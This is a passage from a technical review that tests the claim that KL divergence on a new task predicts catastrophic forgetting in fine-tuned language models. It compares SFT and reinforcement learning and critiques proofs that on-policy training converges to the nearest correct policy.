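The high R² is weaker evidence than the shared curve. Higher learning rates and longer training increase both KL and forgetting, so the two would rise together even if neither caused the other. But this shared dependence alone would not put different methods on the same curve. The two arbitrary labelings gave different trade-offs between digit accuracy and forgetting, yet their curves of forgetting against KL coincided.

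The fit was looser for the language models, with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld's group attributes the remaining scatter to noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy, noting that the fit's errors average zero. But the errors of any least-squares quadratic with a constant term average zero, whether the scatter comes from noise or from a cause the fit leaves out.

### Rival predictors

The group fitted the same kind of curve to other measures of change in the small network:

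| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL, KL(π0 \|\| π) | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL, KL(π \|\| π0) | 0.93 |
| Total variation between output distributions | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Activation change, L1 | 0.52 |
| Activation change, L2 | 0.55 |

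Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The L1 norm of a change is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. The spectral norm of a change in a weight matrix is the largest factor by which that change can stretch an input. The group also considered the sparsity and rank of the weight changes, but neither distinguished the methods.

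Forward KL predicts forgetting best, though reverse KL is only 0.03 behind. The distinction matters because the theoretical argument that on-policy training finds a nearby solution concerns reverse KL. A proof that reinforcement learning keeps reverse KL small would therefore explain its low forgetting only where forward and reverse KL rise and fall together, as they apparently do in ParityMNIST.

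The group measured every distance between output distributions on digits, but in this experiment it could easily have measured KL on clothing, the old task, too. If KL on clothing predicted forgetting at least as well, KL on digits might be just a convenient proxy for it. The closest measure in the table is the Fisher-weighted weight change, which uses inputs from the old task. For a small weight change δ, ½δᵀFδ approximates the KL on those inputs. The Fisher-weighted change has a low R² of 0.58, perhaps because fine-tuning moved the weights too far for the approximation to hold.

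### The oracle labels and the distilled network

If forgetting depends on KL alone, SFT should cause little forgetting when its labels come from the fully accurate distribution closest to the base model's own. To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated that distribution for each digit image and drew SFT labels from it. SFT on these oracle labels preserved more of the old task than GRPO did and gave the experiment's best trade-off between the old and new tasks. The damage SFT does therefore depends heavily on which correct answers are used as labels.

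The group cannot have used the formula printed for the oracle. It defines the oracle as the distribution q that minimizes KL(π0 || q) among those that give wrong labels zero probability. The base network gives every label some probability, so this divergence is infinite for every permitted q, and none is closer than the others.

One natural correction is to minimize KL(q || π0) instead, as the paper does in its theory section. Another is to keep the printed direction but sum only over correct labels. Both give the filtered model, which is the base model with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to one. If the base network gives each of the five even labels 0.18 and each of the five odd labels 0.02, the oracle for an even digit gives each even label 0.20. The error is therefore probably in the write-up and not in the experiment.

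The infinity is still a problem for the law. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the forward KL for a prompt into three parts:

KL(π0 || π) = KL between the success rates + p0 KL(π0⁺ || π⁺) + (1 − p0) KL(π0⁻ || π⁻).

Here p0 is the base model's probability of answering correctly, and the superscripts mark each model's distribution over its correct and its incorrect answers. If the base model is right 60% of the time, the first part is 1.18 nats when the trained model reaches 99% accuracy and 2.09 nats at 99.9%. It grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%, even if the model's preferences among correct answers never change. Taken literally, the law therefore predicts more and more forgetting as training removes the model's last errors. *Denser ≠ Better* assumes a more careful version of the law in its theory,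 and applies it only to policies with equal success on the new task. The first part is then the same for every policy, so only the other two can explain a difference in forgetting.

The oracle result also has a simple explanation. In pretraining, all five correct digits were equally likely labels, so the base network's preferences among them should be roughly even. The oracle labels then nearly match the pretraining labels, and SFT on them should change the outputs, weights and activations very little. The test confirms a prediction of the law, but the result would have been the same if some other change that accompanies KL caused the forgetting.

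In a second test, the group used SFT to train a network on labels generated by an RL-trained network. With suitable settings, the student matched its teacher's accuracy on the new task and retention of the old one to within noise. This supports the view that the output distribution a network learns matters more than the procedure used to train it.

### Weaker correlations in language models

*Retaining by Doing* tested the law on its two smaller models. It estimated KL(π0 || π) from 100 evaluation examples of each target task and compared this estimate with the average drop on the other tasks. Self-SFT again means training on correct answers generated by the initial model. GRPO used a KL penalty with coefficient β = 0.05.

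| Model and target task | Self-SFT: KL / drop | SFT: KL / drop | GRPO: KL / drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
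| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

GRPO has the smallest KL and the smallest drop in every row, as the law predicts. The penalty may be partly responsible for the small KL, so these numbers do not show how close to the base model GRPO would have stayed without it.

The two kinds of SFT fit the law less well. In four of the six rows, the kind with the larger KL forgot less. The correlation between KL and drop is 0.52 across all 18 results, but 0.37 among the 12 SFT and Self-SFT results. Much of the overall correlation therefore comes from the contrast between GRPO and SFT, which might differ in other ways that affect forgetting.

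KL fails more clearly as a predictor of forgetting when compared across tasks. Llama lost no points after GRPO on Countdown, with a KL of 70.6, but lost 26 points after SFT on IFEval, with a KL of 61.1. Qwen lost 14 points after Self-SFT on MMLU, with a KL of only 3.0. Differences in response length probably explain some of this, because whole-response KL adds up over tokens. Even so, a developer could not use a KL value to predict how much a model would forget without first fitting a curve for that task.

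Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested the law on larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They trained the models to absorb new documents, either invented news stories or biomedical texts, using ordinary fine-tuning and several gentler variants. They then correlated per-token KL on the training domain with losses in instruction following and mathematics. The eight correlations ranged from −0.55 to +0.54, and three were negative. Each was computed from about six trained models, and with so few points, unrelated quantities correlate beyond ±0.5 nearly a third of the time. The results therefore neither support nor refute the law at this scale.

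In the same experiments, some skills declined much more than others. After fine-tuning on the news stories, Qwen 7B dropped from 80.7 to 65.8 on IFEval and from 49.9 to 24.5 on hard math problems, but only from 53.7 to 52.3 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. Models tended to lose the most on benchmarks where post-training had helped them most. The correlation between a benchmark's gain from post-training and its later loss was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three of the four models tested, and 0.56 for the fourth. A single KL value on the new task cannot predict these differences between old skills, though it might still track the average loss.

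*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta et al., 2026) found that the relationship between KL and forgetting depends on the training method. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on Countdown with evolution strategies and with GRPO, then tested its common-sense inference on HellaSwag. Evolution strategies train a model without gradients. They add random noise to all the weights of 30 copies, score each copy's answers, and move the model toward the noise that worked best. Under this method, KL rose during training and HellaSwag accuracy fell by about 10%. Under GRPO with a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.001), accuracy stayed stable over a broader range of KL values and showed no association with KL. The method that forgot also changed the weights about a thousand times as much, although weight change was a poor predictor of forgetting in ParityMNIST.

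*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* reports that the model trained with reinforcement learning had a larger forward KL than the SFT model but still kept more old skills. The comparison does not test the law directly, because the researchers measured KL on the old tasks. They also started reinforcement learning from the SFT model, not the base model. Reinforcement learning must therefore have restored some of the skills lost during SFT, even though it moved the model's outputs farther from the base model's. This is possible because a model can change its wording a great deal without changing its answers, and either kind of change can increase KL.

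### Why a shift on one task should harm another

Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know the mechanism behind the law, but they offer a clue from ParityMNIST. For each training step, they compared the direction of the weight update with the direction that most increases the error on clothing. Steps that produced a larger KL change on digits pointed more in the harmful direction. They measured this with cosine similarity, which ignores the length of a step, so larger steps alone don't explain the pattern.

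The shared outputs in ParityMNIST offer a simple explanation. A network can learn to label every even digit 0 partly by raising output 0 in general, but that output also stands for a category of clothing. The flag lets the network tell the two tasks apart, but fine-tuning on digits doesn't force it to keep using the flag.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* works out a related mechanism exactly in a model simple enough for proofs. Every question has the answer yes or no, and each answer can be worded in several ways. Each wording a has a weight vector w_a, its score is the dot product of w_a with a vector x that represents the prompt, and the model picks the wording with the highest score. The paper splits w_a into the average weight vector of all wordings with the same meaning and a remainder, which it calls style.

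When a teacher prefers one wording of yes, SFT raises that wording's score by adding multiples of the new prompts' vectors to its weights. The parts that the new prompts have in common accumulate. Starting from a model with no preference among wordings, the expected style change perpendicular to the direction that separates yes from no is

(η/2)(ρ(a) − 1/M) μ,

where η is the step size, ρ(a) is how often the teacher uses wording a for that answer, M is the number of wordings, and μ is the average vector of the new prompts. An old prompt that resembles μ now gives the favored wording a higher score as well. If the right answer there is no, the boost can be enough to make yes win. The model then gets an old question wrong because it learned a habit of phrasing, although every training answer was correct.

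With exact policy gradients, equivalent wordings earn the same reward and start with the same probability, so they all receive the same update and no style preference develops. The paper proves that reinforcement learning then makes no errors on the old task, while SFT does if the new prompts have a nonzero average and the teacher's preference is stronger for one answer than for the other. In simulations of eight tasks in a row, with updates averaged over 10,000 prompts, SFT caused forgetting at every learning rate, while reinforcement learning caused none. With only 25 prompts per task, reinforcement learning also caused forgetting, though less than SFT. The gap in the averaged simulations disappeared when the teachers had no preference among wordings.

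This explains the ParityMNIST results well. Labeling every even digit 0 is an extreme style preference, while the oracle labels reflect almost no style preference. In the three-part formula, a style preference appears in the KL between distributions over correct answers, so forward KL on the new task would rise along with the damage.

The same model also provides a counterexample to the law that KL predicts forgetting. With small enough steps, SFT's errors on both tasks shrink to zero if training continues indefinitely, because the growing margin between yes and no eventually outweighs the style effect. Forward KL grows without limit as the probability of wrong answers approaches zero. As KL grows, forgetting first rises and then falls. The proof covers only a linear model with fixed prompt representations. Language models change theirs during training, so they may behave differently. Still,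 the proof shows that a close link between KL and forgetting over ordinary training lengths need not hold in general.

KL might also track benchmark losses simply because both measure outputs, which change faster than internal representations do. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* reports evidence of this difference in transformers that learned an artificial grammar and then trained on sequences generated without some of its rules. The transformers soon stopped using the deleted rules, but their representations kept the relevant information for much longer.

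### Lowering the divergence on purpose

If KL on the new task causes forgetting, limiting it during SFT should protect old skills. Padmanabhan and colleagues tried adding a KL penalty of 0.1 to SFT, with mixed results. On the news stories, the penalty raised Qwen 2.5 3B's math score from 23.9 to 36.2, close to its original 37.2, but the model also learned less of the news. Qwen 7B recovered only 3 of the 25 points it had lost in math, and Llama 8B's IFEval score was 3 points lower with the penalty than without it. The paper does not establish how much the penalty reduced KL in each case, so it could have failed in some cases because it reduced KL too little.

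Controlling KL on old material seems to work more reliably. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) mixed pretraining data into fine-tuning, a method called replay. Replay greatly reduced forgetting, and it worked better when the loss penalized the model's KL on that data than when it trained the model to predict the next token. Developers who don't have the original corpus can approximate this by having the language model generate text that resembles its pretraining data.

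*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization* trained Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on chat, using correct answers from the earlier model to constrain them during chat training. Constraining only the distribution over correct answers preserved about as much mathematical skill as constraining the full forward KL, or slightly more. Adding a term to maintain the overall rate of correct answers did not consistently help. The harmful part of the divergence in these runs was apparently the shift in probability among correct answers, as in the model with several wordings of yes and no.

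## The argument that on-policy training finds the nearest solution

In ParityMNIST, fine-tuning on labels from the filtered model gave the best trade-off between the old task and the new one. The experimenters had to calculate those labels, but Shenfeld and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning moves toward the same solution using only scores. According to their theorem, policy gradient training with a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty converges to the fully correct policy with the smallest reverse KL, KL(π || π0), among all those the model can represent. If this held for language models, it would explain why they stay near the base model even though the objective doesn't refer to it.

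### Discarding the wrong answers

Dymetman uses a toy prompt with five possible outputs. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are correct, so the model is right half the time. Sampling from this model and throwing away the wrong outputs gives the filtered model, whose distribution is (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0).

The proof begins by showing that no other fully correct distribution is as close to the base model in reverse KL. Let π0(S) be the base model's success rate. On correct outputs, the base model's probability is π0(S) times the filtered model's. Substituting this into the definition of KL gives, for any fully correct distribution q,

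KL(q || π0) = KL(q || filtered model) − ln π0(S).

The last term is the same for every q, and the KL on the right is zero only when q is the filtered model. The smallest possible distance is therefore −ln 0.5 = 0.693 nats.

| Fully correct policy | KL from the filtered model | Reverse KL from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 0 | 0.693 |
| Equal shares for outputs 1, 2 and 3 | 0.052 | 0.745 |
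| Always output 2 | 0.821 | 1.514 |
| Always output 1 | 1.609 | 2.303 |

Any method that makes the model fully correct must move it at least 0.693 nats from the base model. Any further distance depends on which correct answers the model gives, and it can be very large if the model learns from a teacher whose correct answers are rare under the base model.

The unavoidable part depends only on how often the base model succeeds. It is 2.3 nats at a success rate of 10%, 4.6 at 1%, and 13.8 at one in a million. The nearest solution to an unfamiliar task can therefore be far from the base model. This is consistent with the severe forgetting that *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* found on tasks where the model gave correct answers low probability.

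### A policy gradient step as fine-tuning on correct samples

With a reward of 1 or 0 and no baseline, wrong samples contribute nothing to the policy gradient. Let q be the filtered version of the current policy π, and π(S) the current success rate. Then

∇J = π(S) E[∇ log π(y)], with y from q.

The expectation is the gradient that SFT would follow on data from q. It is also the direction that most quickly reduces KL(q || π) while q stays fixed. So a policy gradient step is an SFT step toward the model's own correct answers, scaled by the model's success rate. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient, so the result also applies to methods that use advantages.

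Ghosh, Machado and Le Roux (2020), in *An operator view of policy gradient methods*, had already proved this for any positive reward. The target is then the current policy with each response's probability multiplied by its reward and renormalized. They also showed that the target's average reward is 1 + Var(R)/E[R]² times the current policy's. If the reward is 1 or 0, the target always succeeds, whatever the current success rate, but if the reward is graded and hardly varies, the target is barely better than the current policy.

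The equation describes a single prompt. When a model trains on many prompts, the factor π(S) gives more weight to prompts the model already answers well. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes these weights again. Shenfeld and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, a variant without this division, in their language-model runs. If no single set of model parameters can fit every prompt's target, the prompt weights affect the compromise that training reaches, and the theorem does not cover that case.

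### Alternating the two operations

The theorem describes a procedure that repeats two operations:

- filter the current policy π_t to get q_t;
- choose as π_{t+1} the representable policy with the smallest KL(q_t || π).

If the model can represent any distribution over the outputs, it matches the filtered model after one round, and further rounds change nothing. In the five-output example, its distribution becomes (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0).

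The argument is longer for a model that can represent only some distributions. Shenfeld and colleagues claim that exact alternation then converges to the nearest representable solution if the policies form an exponential family. In such a family, log-probabilities are weighted sums of fixed features, minus a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To show convergence, their appendix relies on classical results about expectation-maximization (EM), a statistical method that alternates in the same way.

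A small example contradicts the claim. Suppose a policy writes two binary digits independently. The first is 1 with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.8. Only the output 01 is wrong. Independent digits form an exponential family, so the best refit matches how often each digit is 1 among the correct outputs.

| Policy | P(first digit is 1) | P(second digit is 1) | Success rate | Reverse KL from the start |
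|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.80 | 60% | 0 |
| After one round | 0.83 | 0.67 | 89% | 0.29 |
| After two rounds | 0.94 | 0.63 | 96% | 0.54 |
| Limit of the procedure | 1.00 | 0.60 | 100% | 0.80 |
| Nearest fully correct policy | 1.00 | 0.80 | 100% | 0.69 |

The nearest solution changes only the first digit, making it always 1. But discarding 01 removes many outputs whose second digit is 1, so each refit also lowers the probability that the second digit is 1. The two digits are correlated in the filtered distribution, and a policy that generates them independently cannot reproduce that correlation.

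The results on EM do not show that training ends at the fully correct policy nearest the original. They guarantee that KL(q_t || π_t), which here equals −ln of the success rate, does not rise from one round to the next. This KL is zero for every fully correct policy, so the guarantee does not distinguish the nearest one from the others. Each round moves the policy toward the fully correct policy closest to the current one, and many such rounds need not end at the one closest to the original. In this example the error is modest, since training ends 0.80 nats from the original policy and the nearest fully correct policy is 0.69 nats away.

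### Small steps instead of full refits

Actual training takes one small step toward q_t in each round instead of refitting the policy exactly, then samples again to get a new target. Ghosh and colleagues treat the two procedures as different algorithms and call the one with exact refits OP-REINFORCE. They prove that every stationary point of the average reward is also a fixed point of OP-REINFORCE. This doesn't determine which policy either algorithm reaches, because every fully correct policy is a stationary point.

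The five-output example shows why the difference matters. If the policy is a softmax with a separate score for each output, the first gradient step raises the score of output 2 by 2.2 times as much as that of output 1, which changes their relative probabilities. A full refit would later correct this change because its target stays fixed. Ordinary training instead gets its next target by filtering the changed policy.

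Shenfeld and colleagues claim that imperfect refits lead to the same limit if their errors add up to a finite number. This is also false in general. Suppose the first refit in the five-output example produces (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.005, 0.005), an error of 2.64 nats. If every later refit is exact, the total error stays at 2.64 nats, but the policy settles at about (0.98, 0.01, 0.01, 0, 0). That is 2.18 nats from the base model, about three times the minimum. Later rounds don't use the original proportions, so they cannot restore them.

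*Retaining by Doing* tests two procedures that train on the model's own correct answers, Iterative-SFT and Self-SFT. Both are closer to full refits than GRPO is. Self-SFT trains only on correct answers sampled from the initial model, so its target for each prompt is the nearest solution. It still caused severe forgetting, unlike Iterative-SFT.

The likely reason, given earlier, is that training on stored samples makes their exact wordings more probable. The theorem assumes that the refit uses the whole filtered distribution, but the group sampled only five answers per prompt. In ParityMNIST, where each image has ten possible labels, fitting the filtered model worked well. The Self-SFT result suggests that frequent resampling protects language models partly by preventing memorization, which is a different benefit from having a nearby target.

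### Policies that still make mistakes

The convergence claim also rests on two conflicting assumptions. It assumes that every policy in the family has full support, meaning that it gives every output nonzero probability, and that the family contains a fully correct policy, which must give wrong outputs zero probability. The usual fix is to include the limits of sequences of policies in the family. In the five-output example, the softmax approaches the filtered model as the scores of outputs 4 and 5 fall toward minus infinity.

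Real training stops before that point, so the useful comparison is with the nearest policy at the same accuracy. Dymetman shows that this policy keeps the base model's proportions among the correct outputs and among the wrong ones. Its reverse KL at accuracy μ is

μ ln[μ/π0(S)] + (1 − μ) ln[(1 − μ)/(1 − π0(S))].

For a base model that is right half the time, the distances in both directions are as follows.

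| Accuracy of the nearest policy | Reverse KL, KL(π \|\| π0) | Forward KL, KL(π0 \|\| π) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 99% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.69 | 2.76 |
| 100% | 0.693 | infinite |

The theorem concerns reverse KL, while the proposed forgetting law uses forward KL. If the model can represent every distribution, the same policy is nearest by both measures at any given accuracy below 100%. But a limit on reverse KL places no limit on forward KL, so a guarantee about reverse KL would not limit the forgetting that the law predicts.

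Below 100% accuracy, the reward can also be higher for a policy farther from the base model. Dymetman compares two policies in the five-output example. The first is right 93% of the time and keeps the base model's proportions among correct answers. The second is right 98% of the time but gives output 3 a probability of 0.88. Their reverse KLs from the base model are 0.44 and 1.22. Without a KL penalty, the second policy scores higher because the reward depends only on accuracy.

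### Neural networks and the nearest policy

Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the policies a neural network can represent do not generally form an exponential family, which may prevent exact convergence. They present the theorem as an explanation of the tendency seen in practice. The two-digit example shows that convergence can fail even when the policies do form an exponential family.

Dymetman gives an example in which the policy cannot represent the filtered model. The policy writes three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and the output is correct if the first and last symbols match. Its choice of the last symbol can depend only on the middle one, so it cannot copy the first. The base model, which has no such restriction, is correct about 35% of the time, and its filtered model gives some probability to each of the nine correct sequences.

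Gradient ascent with a weak KL penalty (β = 0.1) put 97% of the probability on the sequence 000. A policy that always starts and ends with 0 but varies the middle symbol would also be fully correct. The restricted policy can represent this solution, and with the right proportions of middle symbols, it is closer to the base model than always writing 000. Training therefore missed a nearer solution, even though the penalty favored staying close to the base model.

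A language model can look back at everything it has written so far, so this restriction does not apply to it. But Dymetman cites proofs that, for some base models and simple correctness checks, no standard autoregressive model can match the filtered model. To generate beginnings in the right proportions, a model may need to compute how many correct endings each one allows, which can be very hard.

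The KL measurements in *Retaining by Doing* allow a rough check on how close real training comes to the nearest solution. The nearest policy with accuracy μ has a forward KL of at most −ln(1 − μ), whatever the base model's success rate. This bound is 6.9 nats for a prompt that the trained model answers correctly 99.9% of the time. The forward KL after GRPO on Countdown was far higher, at 70.6 nats for Llama 1B and 34.9 for Qwen 1.5B.

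If these are totals per response, as their size suggests, GRPO stayed much closer to the base model than SFT did but ended far from the nearest policy. Some of the excess divergence probably comes from changes in wording that don't affect the reward. These runs also had a KL penalty, which should have kept the divergence down. The evidence therefore suggests that on-policy training finds a nearer solution than SFT does, but not the nearest one.

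### One bell curve or two

*Retaining by Doing* offers another explanation, based on which direction of KL each method minimizes relative to a target distribution. SFT minimizes KL(target || π), which becomes large if the policy gives little probability to something the target often produces. The policy therefore tends to spread over all the target's peaks, or modes, which is called mode-covering behavior. RL minimizes KL(π || target), which penalizes the policy for producing things the target rarely produces. A policy can keep this small by settling on a single peak, which is called mode-seeking behavior.

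By that reasoning, SFT should preserve old skills better, because it trains the policy to cover everything. Howard Chen and colleagues used the bell-curve simulations mentioned earlier to explain why experiments show the opposite. Each output in these simulations is a single number. The ideal policy combines two bell curves: one centered at −3, which represents old knowledge and holds 75% of the probability, and one centered at 3.5 for the new task. SFT trains on samples from the new-task curve, while the stand-in for reinforcement learning trains on samples from the policy being trained. Each run stops after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the policy's overlap with the new-task curve has risen by 0.9.

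When the policy was a single bell curve, SFT lost slightly less of the overlap with old knowledge than the reinforcement learning stand-in did (0.64 against 0.70), as usually expected. SFT stretched the curve across both peaks, so more of it remained over the old peak.

The group then gave the policy a second, smaller curve centered at 0.5. On-policy training could move this curve to the new task without disturbing the old one much. SFT stretched the smaller curve and then took probability from the old curve, which reduced the old overlap by 0.12. Chen and colleagues argue that language models resemble this case because they already have many modes before fine-tuning.

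The two-curve comparison used a learning rate of 0.15 for SFT and 0.01 for the reinforcement learning stand-in. SFT did not reach the new task at 0.01. The smaller curve also began only 3 units from its target, and on-policy training started to damage old knowledge at starting distances of between 4 and 6 units.

### What the target contains

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, replaced the two-curve simulation with proofs, so their results do not depend on a choice of learning rate. Let w be the share of probability that the policy gives to the old curve, and α the share it should keep. If the curves do not overlap and already have the right shapes, the two objectives reduce to

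- SFT on new-task samples: −ln(1 − w);
- on-policy training toward the full target: w ln(w/α) + (1 − w) ln[(1 − w)/(1 − α)].

The SFT loss is smallest at w = 0, so long enough training removes the old curve entirely, even though the policy began with a perfect copy of it. The 0.12 loss in the simulation was therefore only the damage done by the time training stopped. The on-policy loss is smallest at w = α, so the old curve keeps its proper share. Both minima stay in the same places when the curves overlap.

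However, the comparison changes the target as well as the direction of KL. The SFT target contains only the new task, while the on-policy target also contains the old knowledge. Either direction of KL is zero when the policy matches its target, so direction alone cannot determine whether the old curve survives at the optimum. On-policy training toward the new-task curve alone would also end at w = 0. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that if a fraction λ of the SFT samples comes from the old curve, the policy ends with w = λ. In this model, retention at the optimum depends on whether the target includes old knowledge.

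In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty brings the old knowledge into the target. *Retaining by Doing* uses the identity given earlier, that maximizing the penalized reward is the same as minimizing KL(π || target), where the target is proportional to π0 exp(R/β). This requires β above 0, because at β = 0 the formula divides by zero and the reward no longer defines a single target.

Taking the limit doesn't help, because the target then approaches the filtered model. As Dymetman points out, KL(π || filtered model) is infinite for any policy that ever makes a mistake. The identity therefore cannot explain the same paper's finding that GRPO usually forgot no more without the penalty than with it.

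In the two-curve model with β = 0, the objective is w r_old + (1 − w) r_new, where r_old and r_new are the average rewards of outputs from the old and new curves. Whenever the new curve earns more, the objective is highest at w = 0. KL-free training therefore also removes the old curve, even though all its samples come from the policy itself. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan find that TTT-Discover, a 2026 method whose objective strongly favors high-reward outputs, can likewise move all the probability to the mode with the higher reward without a strong enough KL term.

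Their paper also examines whether training distorts the old curve itself. When the policy's old curve is already in the right place, on-policy training toward the full target moves its center only to the extent that the curves overlap. For curves of equal width, the chance of attributing an old sample to the new-task curve is at most

½ √[(1 − α)/α] exp(−δ²/8),

where δ is the distance between their centers in standard deviations. With α = 0.75, the limit is 17.5% at a distance of 2, 3.9% at 4 and 0.3% at 6. Separation protects the old curve's shape under SFT too, but that is little help when SFT removes its probability.

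The two-curve model fits language models least well in how it treats competition for probability. It puts old knowledge and the new task in one distribution, so any probability the new task gains comes from the old curve. A language model has a separate distribution for each prompt, so giving better answers to chemistry questions takes no probability away from good answers to programming questions. The programming answers get worse only if training on chemistry changes weights that both use, and the two-curve model can't represent this because it has no prompts.

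## What gradient ascent does to the balance among correct answers

Dymetman points out that without a KL penalty, all fully correct policies get the same 1-or-0 reward. So only the path that gradient ascent takes can lead training to the one closest to the base model. For a simple policy, this path has an exact formula. The path stays near that closest policy for a while, then moves away and ends at a policy that always gives the same answer.

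### One logit per response

Consider a single prompt with a short list of possible responses. The policy stores one adjustable number z for each response, called a logit. The probability of response a is π(a) = exp(z_a)/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(z) over all responses. Let V be the success rate, which is the total probability of the correct responses. The gradient of V with respect to the logit of response a is

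- π(a)(1 − V) if a is correct;
- −π(a)V if a is wrong.

In very small steps, gradient ascent changes each logit at this rate. The log-ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so for correct responses 1 and 2,

d/dt log(π1/π2) = (π1 − π2)(1 − V).

The right side is positive whenever response 1 is more likely than response 2, so response 1 gains on response 2 even though both earn the same reward. This happens because the policy samples the likelier response more often, and each correct sample reinforces the sampled response by the same amount. The difference in how often the two are reinforced grows with the gap in their probabilities. The effect fades only as V approaches 1.

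*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for a model that mixes several fixed behaviors, with one logit for each, and calls it amplification. GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't remove amplification. For a single prompt with 1-or-0 rewards and no clipping, the division multiplies the expected gradient by a factor that depends only on the success rate and the group size, so the policy follows the same path at a different speed.

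### The path to a single answer

Barzdukas and colleagues solve the equation by tracking exp(−z) instead of z. This quantity falls by the same amount for every correct response. If τ is the total fall since the start of training, the weight of correct response a, before normalization, is

π0(a) / (1 − τπ0(a)).

The rates of change of all the logits add up to V(1 − V) − (1 − V)V = 0, so the sum of the logits stays constant. The wrong logits therefore fall by the same total amount that the correct ones rise, which determines the weights of the wrong responses.

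The paper proves that the wrong responses lose all their probability in the limit, but it does not show how the correct responses divide it. With 1-or-0 rewards, we can work this out because the sum of the logits is constant. If every correct logit stayed finite, the wrong logits would have to fall without limit for their probability to vanish, and the sum would change, so some correct logit must rise without limit. By the formula, the weight of response a becomes infinite when τ reaches 1/π0(a), which happens first for the correct response with the highest π0(a). That response ends up with all the probability, unless several are tied for the highest, in which case they share it equally.

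The next table applies the formula to Dymetman's example of five outputs, which have base probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. The first three outputs are correct. The table's figures are new calculations, not results from a paper.

| τ | Accuracy | Shares of outputs 1, 2 and 3 among correct answers | Reverse KL from the base model | Smallest reverse KL at that accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
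| 0 | 50% | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 74.9% | 0.16, 0.49, 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 87.7% | 0.12, 0.55, 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 97.4% | 0.06, 0.69, 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 4.4 | 99.6% | 0.02, 0.87, 0.11 | 1.08 | 0.67 |
| 4.5 | 99.93% | 0.01, 0.95, 0.04 | 1.31 | 0.69 |
| 4.55 (limit) | 100% | 0, 1, 0 | 1.51 | 0.69 |

Up to about 88% accuracy, the policy is almost as close to the base model as any policy that accurate can be. Most of the imbalance develops while training removes the last few percent of errors. In the limit, the policy's reverse KL is more than twice that of the filtered model, which is where training should end according to the theorem by Shenfeld and colleagues. A lack of flexibility can't explain this gap, because the policy can represent any distribution over the five outputs.

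The imbalance matters less for forward KL, the quantity in the proposed forgetting law. At 97.4% accuracy the forward KL is 1.23 nats, of which 1.14 come from the higher success rate alone. If the law held exactly, a model at this point on the path would forget only a little more than the nearest policy would.

### The natural gradient keeps the proportions

The natural policy gradient, another version of gradient ascent, does reach the filtered model. It measures the size of a step by the change in the probabilities rather than in the logits. To do this, it multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the policy's Fisher information matrix. For the softmax policy above, this cancels the factor π(a), so every correct logit rises at the same rate relative to the wrong ones, whether its response is common or rare.

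As Barzdukas and colleagues note, the natural gradient never changes the ratios between equally good options. After training for time t, the policy is proportional to π0 exp(tR), which is also the optimum under a KL penalty with β = 1/t. At each level of accuracy it reaches, the policy is therefore the one closest to the base model π0 in KL divergence, and the probability of error shrinks exponentially with t.

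Two papers prove similar results for problems that involve a sequence of decisions. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that the standard natural gradient converges to the projection of the initial policy onto the set of optimal policies, under a distance that generalizes KL. *Fisher-Rao Gradient Flows of Linear Programs and State-Action Natural Policy Gradients* (2024) shows that another variant converges exponentially fast to the KL projection of the starting distribution over states and actions.

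One reinforcement learning algorithm finds the nearest solution without a penalty, but developers don't train language models with it because it requires inverting the Fisher matrix. That matrix has one row and one column for every weight, so it is far too large to invert for a network with billions of weights. Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales the gradient of each weight separately, which does not make the same correction as the inverse Fisher matrix.

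### Slow convergence and early stopping

Under the ordinary gradient, the success rate rises at the rate

dV/dt = c V²(1 − V)²,

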